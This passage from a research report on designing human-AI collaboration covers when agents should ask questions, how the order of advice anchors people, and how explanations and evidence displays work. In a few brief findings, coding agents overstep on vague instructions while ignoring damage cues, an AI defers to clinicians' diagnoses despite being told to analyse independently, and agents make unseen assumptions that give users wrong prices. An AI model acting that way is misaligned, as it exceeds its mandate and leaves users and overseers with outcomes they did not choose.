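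When the officer is busy, the agent asks less, but it also excludes more applications without permission, which a designer may not want. Following Horvitz's principle about attention, the agent could instead hold the question until it will be less distracting. For most exclusions, it can leave the application in the pile and ask later without causing any harm.

### When people welcome an interruption

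Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip known as Clippy, is the standard example of getting this wrong. It monitored what people did in a document and offered help, most famously when someone started a letter. Typing "Dear" makes it very likely that someone is writing a letter, but it is weak evidence that they want help, and the formula should use only the probability that they want help. Many users found the offers irritating. Microsoft switched the assistant off by default in 2001 and later removed it.

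Recovering from an interruption can take much longer than answering it. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover when interrupted while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when interrupted during work on architecture or security.

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested how often a programming assistant should offer suggestions unprompted. Sixty-five students each spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. Two of these waited at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions. The third, "persistent" version waited only 5 seconds and showed five suggestions at a time instead of three. All three raised the percentage of test cases the students' code passed by about 12% to 18%. However, 80% and 90% of students preferred the two slower versions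 to ordinary chat, while only 47% preferred the persistent one.

Unlike the ordinary assistant, the proactive ones had access to the student's code, so some of the gain probably came from better information. A reactive assistant with the same access might have achieved part of that gain.

These assistants treated a pause in typing as a chance to help. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) found that a pause could be a bad time to interrupt, because programmers who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. Eighteen programmers used three versions of a programming agent, two of them proactive. They engaged with 53% of the agent's 398 proactive acts, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They engaged more often when the agent acted after they had changed several lines (about 73%) or run the program (about 67%).

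Chen's students may have tolerated help during pauses because it appeared as one-line summaries in a side panel, which they could expand or ignore. Pu's agent, by contrast, could edit the code directly. In Pu's study, people rated disruption at 1.6 out of 7 without proactive help and 4.6 with it. A version with a visible cursor for the agent and separate conversation threads scored 3.8, but with 18 participants this improvement could be due to chance.

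In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) studied fifteen professional developers who used a proactive assistant in their ordinary work for five days. The assistant made 229 offers. The developers took up 52% of those that followed a commit, when a programmer saves a finished piece of work to the project's history. When the assistant followed up on an AI edit they had just rejected, they took up 31% of its offers and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

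The study counted an offer as taken up when a developer opened it, which doesn't show that the offer was useful. Only 27% of the developers rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable. The number of machines in active use also fell from 18 to 8 over the five days, so the later figures may overrepresent people who liked the assistant. Even so, this study, like Pu's, supports waiting until the person finishes something. A system working with the grants officer would therefore hold its questions until the officer closes a file.

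An agent that is about to depart from the agreed plan shouldn't wait for a break before interrupting the user, because every further step may be wasted. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%).

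### Agents that ask selectively

An agent that already has a task has to decide whether the instructions are complete enough to carry on. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing information from software-repair tasks. Models had difficulty telling the incomplete tasks from the complete ones, but when they interacted with the user on incomplete tasks, their performance improved by up to 74% over working alone.

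Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used one agent to edit code and another to watch its progress for signs of missing information. They ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using an incomplete version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The first and last rows below come from *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the work.

| Set-up | Tasks resolved |
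|---|---|
| Incomplete task, no questions | 54.8% |
| Incomplete task, one agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Incomplete task, separate agent looking for gaps | 69.4% |
| Complete task | 70.4% |

The two-agent system recovered about 94% of the performance lost to missing information, compared with 41% for the single agent. According to the same summary, it asked questions on 69% of tasks, about three per task. On the tasks where it didn't ask, it did almost as well as the version that never asked (76.9% against 77.6%), so staying silent did little harm. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the same set-up also resolved 69.4% of tasks, but it asked on 87% of them, with nearly nine questions each time. The success rate alone would not show how much more of the user's time Kimi K2.6 took.

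The problem persists with newer models. *CONTRA* (2026) tested a method that generates many possible questions, then filters out those whose answers wouldn't change the program. With a limit of five questions, the method balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than Edwards and Schuster's approach, which the paper criticises for missing necessary questions. The result held for all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

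The rule also needs a good estimate of *p*. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prompt that makes a model rate, from 0 to 1, how much a request leaves unspecified, and ask for clarification when the rating reaches a threshold. Such a number is useful only if it is calibrated. Suppose the grants agent puts *p* at 0.95 for a group of exclusions, but the officer would want only 80% of them. The agent will act, for an average gain of 4, when asking would have gained 6. The foundation can check calibration by running the agent on last year's applications and counting how often the officer agrees at each level of confidence.

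Agents may also give too little weight to *L*, the harm a mistake would do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on vague instructions for maintaining software systems, in 69 families of tasks based on real incidents. Cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect on whether the agents overstepped. In the grants example, raising *L* from 4 to 20 should move the threshold for acting from 0.5 to 0.9. A designer who can't rely on the agent to make that adjustment can build it into the software, for instance by blocking any rejection letter until the officer confirms it.

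### Asking early, and not too often

An answer to an agent's question becomes less useful as the task progresses. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this in more than 6,000 runs of 84 tasks with missing information, which they gave to the agents at set points. The figures below cover one of their three benchmarks and show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

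| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input (such as which data to use) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns the goal late has to redo most of its work, because the goal shapes everything that follows, but it can partly make up for a missing input by exploring. Gulati and colleagues overstate the harm of late questions when they conclude that asking after the midpoint is worse than never asking. Late information about a goal made almost no difference here, and late information about a constraint still helped on a software benchmark. Some of the averages also rest on few tasks.

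When the models chose when to ask, they asked too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are now old, but the timing curves depend partly on the tasks, so a newer agent should still settle the goal first. The grants agent should ask what counts as need before it scores anything, but the question of which year's accounts to use can wait a little.

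An agent can ask too many questions even when each one seems worth asking. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) reports on language agents that turn an engineer's written brief into a design problem for a computer to solve. Letting the agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. The researchers then let it ask only about items it had marked as assumptions. This stopped the needless questions, but three correct results were lost because the agent didn't ask about some of those assumptions.

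The simple rule sets the burden of each question on the officer at 2 units, however many came before. If the burden instead rises by half a unit with each question, it reaches 7 at the eleventh. In the grants example, asking is never the best option once the burden exceeds about 6.7, so the agent should stop asking after ten questions.

The system can often stay under that limit by asking about the rule behind several cases. Suppose seven exclusions all depend on whether money spent through a local partner counts as spending in the region. One question settles all seven, so asking is worthwhile whenever *p* is between about 0.03 and 0.99.

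### Assistance games

Horvitz's rule deals with one action at a time and takes *p* as given. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) develops a more general account, which researchers now often call an assistance game. A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it observes the human. It needs no separate reward for learning, because a better estimate of θ helps it earn the shared reward.

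One of their examples is a robot that makes paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Without more information, it should make 50 of each, which is worth 50 whatever θ is. If it could ask for the value of θ first, it would make 90 paperclips when θ is above 5/9, 90 staples when θ is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. That is worth about 67.8 on average, a gain of about 17.8, so the robot should ask unless asking would lose more value than that. If it already knew θ, it would gain nothing by asking.

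The human also has a reason to teach the robot. Say a paperclip is worth θ = 0.52, a staple is worth 0.48, and the human makes two items before the robot starts. Two paperclips are worth 1.04, while one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips may infer a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each and the robot infers that the two are valued about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Similarly, the grants officer may do better to start with a borderline application than an easy one, because a decision on it tells the agent more.

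The account relies on several assumptions:

- The human and the robot have the same reward.
- The human knows θ, and it doesn't change during the game.
- Both know the prior distribution over θ.
- Each can see what the other does.

The best pair of strategies also assumes that the two could coordinate perfectly beforehand. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve these games that doesn't require the human to be rational, but the human still has to know θ. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that computing the best strategy during an interaction is generally intractable, but they identify a class of games in which one round is enough to reveal the goal.

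A practical system can approximate the calculation by looking only one step ahead. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each question would improve the result. The agent asks only if the expected improvement is larger than the penalty for asking.

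On a set of household tasks, this method satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an agent that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, the method often found no benefit in asking first. This is a reason for some agents to act and then show the choices they made. The tests used language models as simulated users, each with a definite intention from the start.

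### Questions that create their own answers

A real officer may have no settled view on how much weight to give a charity's need relative to its finances. If the agent asks, the officer may say "60:40" because the screen requires a number. In an assistance game the answer would reveal θ, but here the officer has just made it up, and the agent will apply it to 60 applications as though it were a firm preference.

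The agent could offer "not sure yet" as an answer and keep the weight provisional. It could also show the officer two applications that would rank differently under weights of 60:40 and 40:60, since people often find it easier to choose between cases than between weights. If the officer's choices contradict the stated weight, the agent should point that out and ask again. This takes longer than the formula allows for, because the officer needs time to form an opinion as well as to answer.

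The wording of a question can also push the officer towards an answer. "This charity spends only 40% of its money in the region. Exclude it?" encourages the officer to exclude the charity, while "This charity runs the region's only hospice transport. Keep it despite the spending rule?" encourages the officer to keep it, and both descriptions could be accurate. The analysts in Anthropic's coin-flip trial usually heard the agent's view before they had formed their own, and a leading question has a similar effect.

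If 30% of the officers who would, on reflection, have kept the charity say yes to the first wording, asking is worth 16*p* − 8 instead of 10*p* − 2, and the range in which it is the best option shrinks from 0.2–0.9 to about 0.5–0.86. The agent can't detect this from the answers alone. If it uses them to check its estimates, each mistaken yes will look like evidence that it was right to suspect the charity, and it will become more willing to exclude the next one without asking. A designer can test for the effect by putting each wording to a different group of officers and comparing their answers.

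## Choosing what the system says about a decision and when

Suppose the grants officer must judge, in a close case, how likely a charity is to deliver the project it proposes. The agent has read the file and made its own estimate. The designer can show that estimate immediately, hold it back until the officer has made one, show it with an explanation, or show only the evidence for and against. This choice may change the officer's answer even though the file is the same.

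### Measuring how far advice moves people

Psychologists study how people use advice with the judge-advisor experiment. A participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final answer. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, participants looked at 24 faces and judged how old and how trustworthy each person was. After each judgement, they saw their answer again, were shown "the advice" and could revise. For trustworthiness, the advice was the average answer of 199 earlier participants. In studies of AI, the advice is a model's output.

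Researchers usually express the result as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the officer first puts the charity's chances at 40%, the agent advises 80% and the officer settles on 70%, the weight is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 0.75. The weight is 0 if the officer ignores the advice, 1 if they adopt it completely, and negative if they move away from it. When the advice matches the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so researchers drop those cases, even though agreement may have made the officer more confident.

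In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who saw an AI's assessment after making their own gave it an average weight of about 0.5. The researchers treat this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. But moving halfway towards good advice can be sensible. Suppose, however, that the officer's estimates are typically off by 30 points and the agent's by 15, with independent errors and no general tendency to guess high or low. The weight that minimizes expected squared error is then 30²/(30² + 15²), or 0.8, so an officer who moved halfway would not move far enough. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both relied on the same accounts, the best weight rises to 1 and the officer's own estimate adds nothing.

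The weight of advice therefore can't show whether someone used advice well. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, adds two measures that can. They are essentially *a* and *r* from the eligibility example. The first is the share of right corrections that people accept, and the second is the share of wrong corrections that they resist.

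Whether advice comes from a person or a machine may matter less than expected. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) presents data from an earlier experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people revised their answers by similar amounts whether equivalent advice was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* notes that the wider research on whether people favour or avoid advice from algorithms remains inconclusive.

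The formula also requires a first estimate, so every experiment that uses it makes people think before they see the advice. Researchers have to compare separate groups to find out what happens when the advice comes first.

### Recommendation first

An officer who sees "80%" before opening the file will probably read it with that number in mind. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 312 people saw an anchor either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. The researchers divided the distance between estimate and anchor by the distance between true value and anchor, so a lower score means a stronger pull. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards. With an anchor of 80 and a true value of 40, the estimates would be about 60 and 53. The experiment tested anchors in general, so the pull of an AI's recommendation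 could be stronger or weaker.

Experience doesn't seem to offer much protection. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which researchers manipulated the asking prices on property listings. Estate agents with seven to nine years' experience on average anchored on the false prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted they had relied on the property and their own judgement. Warnings may not help either. In another study Requarth describes, people wrote essays with biased autocomplete suggestions, and their attitudes shifted towards the views the suggestions favoured, even when the researchers had warned them beforehand.

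Requarth also points out that suggestions can change which questions people think about, even if people reject every suggestion. If the agent writes "80%, despite thin reserves", the officer may decide the reserves are fine and feel independent. But the officer has spent ten minutes on reserves and none on whether anyone in the district wants the project. Something similar may have happened to the analysts in Anthropic's coin-flip trial.

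Early advice can also stop people from admitting they don't know. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time when it was available. Paying them for accuracy raised the second figure only to 7%, though it also made them ask for advice less often and override it more. For the grants officer, "I don't know" is often the most useful answer, because it leads to a phone call to the local council. A screen that opens with 80% makes that call less likely, so it should at least offer "not enough information" as a choice.

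The main advantage of this design is speed. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a stranger earned more than the median income. Those who saw a bare recommendation took about 41 seconds per estimate, the same as those who had no help. But people may be most open to influence when they most need the speed. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* relied more on the AI's assessment when they were under time pressure.

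### The person's judgement first

The obvious remedy is to make the officer commit to an estimate before seeing the agent's. This is a type of cognitive forcing, which means designing a screen so that people must think about a decision before they see or accept advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion and explanation with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

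When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time when picking the ingredient, compared with 48% under cognitive forcing. Forcing raised the share of correct answers on those questions from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% achieved by people with no AI.

Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference (57% correct, compared with 56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, which implies that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from roughly 72% to 67%. People became more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. The three types of forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer asking people for a first estimate to imposing a short delay.

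People found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to handle wrong advice worst with the designs they liked and trusted most, so a satisfaction survey could easily lead a designer to the wrong choice. Buçinca and colleagues checked whether the benefits went mainly to people who enjoy mental effort. Only those people improved significantly on the whole task, but both groups improved by about the same amount at finding the ingredient, so the inequality may be limited to harder decisions.

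Experts who have already made a judgment can be reluctant to change it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies, including *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which radiologists who judged an image before seeing the AI's advice used that advice less, even though the AI was more accurate. In the knee, heart and bowel studies, the clinicians who rejected most of the AI's correct corrections had also made their own diagnoses first.

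#### A trial of both orders

The clinician trial in *From Tool to Teammate* randomised 70 American physicians, in small groups, to see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from.

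| | AI's opinion first | AI's opinion second |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| AI's list included all three of the physicians' own diagnoses | 3% | 48% |

The difference in score was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points, with positive values favouring AI first). Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than a main result would be.

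The 75% score for ordinary resources came from the physicians in the second group before they consulted the AI. The same physicians scored 82% after consulting it, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again. After seeing the AI's opinion, they improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

Anchoring may have done little harm in the trial because the AI was better than the physicians. The AI alone scored 87% in the main analysis (the 90% in the summary is close to the median), so a physician who anchored on it would usually have gained. We can't tell from this result which order is safer when the AI is wrong, or when the person is the better judge.

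The last row of the table shows that the AI unexpectedly anchored on the physician's diagnoses. Physicians in the second group pasted the case and their own answers into the AI together. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's views, but in a sample of 29 cases its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list matched what other physicians had written about the same case only 3% of the time. A second opinion anchored in this way offers reassurance but little new information.

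*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same effect in eight models, run in 21 variants, along with data from the clinician trial. A clinician's reasoning sometimes improved the AI's later recommendations and sometimes made them worse. Telling the model to be independent is evidently not enough, but the software can guarantee independence by running the agent on the file alone, storing its answer before the officer types anything, and then revealing both answers together. The clinician trial didn't do this, so it may understate what a second opinion can contribute.

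Going second added about a minute per case in the trial, a difference that could have been due to chance. Without the six physicians who didn't follow the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. An extra 92 seconds is a small addition to a case that takes more than ten minutes, but over 60 quick eligibility checks it would add about an hour and a half.

### Recommendation with an explanation

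Much of the research on explainable AI was motivated by the hope that explanations would help people reject wrong advice. If the agent explains why it chose 80%, for example, the officer should be able to spot bad reasoning. Early studies seemed to support this hope, because people given explanations made better decisions than people working alone. But in many of those studies the AI was far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanation.

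In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words.

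With beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when people saw only the AI's confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. So the pairs achieved complementary performance, but the explanations didn't contribute to it. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

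The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall, possibly because they doubted its answers without being able to find better ones.

Language models can write fluent explanations instead of just highlighting a few words, but the same problem persists. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People who saw an explanation without sources were right 78% of the time when the model was right and 17% when it was wrong. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. On a shared screen, that could discourage the officer from starting a conversation when one is needed.

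#### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that when people accept bad advice, they have often decided that checking it isn't worth the effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they may reasonably skip it.

Five studies with 731 people tested this using mazes. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested which exit to take, and in some conditions the screen highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighted route reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but made no clear difference in the easy and medium ones. A written route, such as "left, up, right, up", didn't reduce overreliance either, because following it was tedious. People also relied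 less on wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money.

Checking advice is worthwhile when *qD* > *k*, where *q* is the probability that the advice is wrong, *D* is the damage from following wrong advice, and *k* is the effort, in the same units as *D*, of a check that always catches the error.

Suppose 20% of the agent's figures for charity spending are wrong, and following a wrong one does 20 units of damage. The expected damage from accepting a figure is then 4 units. If checking means reading the full accounts, which takes effort equivalent to 10 units, the officer should accept the figure. If the agent links to the right page and checking takes only 1 unit of effort, the officer should check. But if the agent improves until only 2% of its figures are wrong, the expected damage falls to 0.4 units and even the quick check isn't worth doing. People will therefore have good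 reason to check better systems less, unless the possible damage is much larger.

The maze explanations were unusually easy to check, since anyone can see a line crossing a wall. They were also designed to always reveal the AI's mistake. Many explanations of a charity's prospects can't be checked so easily. "The trustees have a strong record" sounds helpful but gives the officer almost nothing to check. A more useful explanation would be "The charity finished two of its last five projects late, and here are the reports", because the officer could read the reports and find out if the claim is false.

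This also suggests an explanation for an odd result in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. For book reviews, explaining the AI's answer made people about 5 points more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy without help, so the errors took little effort to catch.

### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes removing the recommendation. Miller imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you which answer they think is right, even when they aren't confident, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster, yet most decision software behaves like Bluster. Miller calls Prudence's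 approach "evaluative AI".

The case for it rests on two claims. The first concerns control. A recommendation makes the option the machine chose the subject of the discussion, and an explanation gives reasons for that option only. The second concerns how experts think. In the research Miller draws on, experts use intuition to narrow the options to a few, then look for evidence for and against each. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

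Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without ranking them, and the doctor can open any of the three to see the evidence for and against it. Miller thinks cognitive forcing doesn't go far enough, because the system still gives an answer, as Bluster does, but after a pause.

Software can calculate the strength of each piece of evidence. Le and colleagues use a measure called the weight of evidence, the logarithm of how much more likely a fact is if an option is true than if it is false:

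weight of evidence = log [P(fact if true) / P(fact if false)]

Suppose 80% of the foundation's successful projects had a local partner, compared with 40% of the failures. A local partner then doubles the odds of success and has a weight of log 2, or about 0.69. If 10% of the successes and 40% of the failures filed their accounts late, late accounts divide the odds by four and have a weight of about −1.39. A charity that starts with odds of 3 to 1 and has both features ends with odds of 1.5 to 1, so its chance of success drops from 75% to 60%. This assumes the two features are independent once we know whether the project succeeded.

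The screen would show the two weights as bars, one for and one against, and leave the conclusion to the officer. This display isn't completely neutral, since somebody chose which facts to count, and an officer who adds up the bars can work out what the agent would have recommended. The officer also can't learn from it how much the foundation should care about need, a limit that Miller acknowledges.

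#### Two direct tests

Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The third saw evidence for and against each price, but no prediction. Everyone gave a probability for each price, and the researchers graded these with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and the actual outcomes (lower is better).

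| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Total time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing evidence on every price reduced overreliance by about 21 points but increased underreliance by 7 points, and it took no longer. It did not protect people from misleading evidence. In a follow-up where participants explained their answers, everyone in this group misjudged one expensive house as medium-priced because all the evidence pointed that way.

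The researchers chose the 12 houses so that the model was wrong on six of them, which favours any design that makes people resist the model. From the table, we can estimate that switching to evidence on every price gains at most 21 points when the model is wrong and loses about 7 when it is right. If the model were right more than about 76% of the time, people would therefore have made more correct decisions by seeing the prediction, assuming they behaved the same way.

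The other test, by Kornowicz, used a model that was right for 15 of 20 people (75%), close to that break-even point. The 375 participants each judged four strangers' incomes from 20 personal characteristics and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy.

| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| All the evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
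| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The group using evaluative AI, in the last row, had the worst average, not far from the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time. The differences in accuracy between groups weren't statistically significant, but the extra time was. Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence in every round. Miller had conceded that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and the audience that preferred Prudence had not yet had to read any.

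The two results needn't contradict each other, because the experiments used different tasks and models with different error rates, and Kornowicz's participants had to ask for the evidence. Each person in the second experiment also made only four estimates, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Neither experiment tested the situation Miller had in mind, in which an experienced professional is accountable for an important decision and has time to explore it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study that adopts Miller's framework, also warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

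### Matching the design to the decision

The rule for checking can help in choosing which design to try, because the stakes determine *D* and time pressure makes every check more burdensome. The table is for cases where the foundation has already decided to involve a person.

| Stakes | Time pressure | Cost of checking | Design to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Any | Recommendation first, with "not enough information" as an option | Fair on speed; accuracy depends on how good the system is |
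| High | Low | Low | Recommendation with an explanation that exposes errors | Good for mazes, thin for professional work |
| High | Low | High, and the person may know something the file doesn't | Person's judgement first, with the agent's answer stored beforehand | Mixed for asking the person first; thin for storing the answer |
| High | Low | High, with several plausible options | Evidence for and against each option | Thin: two direct tests on lay people, with different results |
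| High | High | Low | Recommendation first, beside the one fact most likely to overturn it | Thin: an extension of the maze results |
| High | High | High | None of the four is reliable | Very thin |

Whether a charity can deliver its project usually belongs in the third row. The officer may have heard that the director left, and seeing an early "80%" from the system could keep the officer from thinking of it.

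The last row might describe an emergency grant after a flood, when the officer must decide by noon and nobody can verify the applicant's accounts. No screen design will make the agent's estimate easier to check in time. The foundation could instead reduce the damage from a mistake, for example by paying a tenth of the grant today and the rest after someone visits.

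## Showing the choices an agent made without being asked

The officer can only weigh advice about decisions that appear on the screen, and an agent makes many others. For example, a request to put small charities first doesn't define "small". Such a request is an underspecified task, meaning it leaves open choices that affect the result. The agent can interrupt the officer about each choice, or make the choice itself and carry on.

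### Right for the task, wrong for the user

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) imagine a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children aged 7 to 9 and 6 adults. The teacher checks the agent's price against the aquarium's website and the school's budget, then tells the agent to buy the tickets. The teacher owes a surcharge on arrival because the agent had assumed all the children lived in the state.

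The price was task-valid, meaning it met every condition in the request, but it wasn't user-valid, because it didn't fit the teacher's circumstances. Checking the website couldn't reveal the problem, since the website did list that price. A more capable agent might make the same mistake, because the request doesn't include where the children live.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the Magentic-UI study's task of pricing a family's aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent assumed that the family lived outside the state, and only two people noticed, one of them because they happened to be watching at the right moment. On the real Seattle Aquarium's site, visitors claim residency by ticking a box, and leaving it unticked also selects a price, so the agent can't avoid choosing.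 On a children's museum site that listed every price on one page, the same agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state, so the assumption seems to have depended on the page's layout.

The aquarium's prices also changed from day to day. The three participants who noticed each wanted a different figure: the average, the maximum and the weekend price.

Larger tests show a similar gap. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play 44 users, who put the same 74 web tasks in their own words. Even when an agent met every requirement of the original task, these simulated users gave it the top rating 63% of the time, compared with 84% when the agent had received the original instruction word for word.

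Agents in that benchmark lost points mainly by doing what the user asked for incorrectly, though. This happened in 60% of the runs that scored lower than the original request, while only 17% lost points solely on requirements the user never mentioned. But the task score would count the teacher's tickets as a success, so it misses this type of failure.

An agent's hidden choices in a data analysis can reverse the conclusion. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that AI analysts reached different but defensible conclusions from the same data. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that giving agents different personas was enough to produce opposing findings. On an immigration dataset that 42 human research teams had also analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between teams of different ideologies.

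### One analysis or several

After an agent finishes its work, an agentic path map shows the route the agent took beside others it could have taken. The teacher would see the price for residents next to the price for everyone else before buying anything. The idea comes from multiverse analysis, in which statisticians run many defensible versions of an analysis to see how much the answer depends on their choices.

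Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested it with 48 people who knew some statistics but not enough to build a multiverse themselves. Each person considered two questions, one about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and one about fights between capuchin monkeys. Experts had specified nine defensible analyses for each question, and the results ranged from positive to negative.

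Participants first recorded a prior belief by marking the answer they thought most likely and a range of plausible alternatives. They then looked at the agent's results and, with the results hidden again, marked their answer a second time to record a posterior belief. For one question they saw only one of nine analyses, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other they saw either three analyses (lowest, median and highest) or all nine, above a grid of the choices behind each one.

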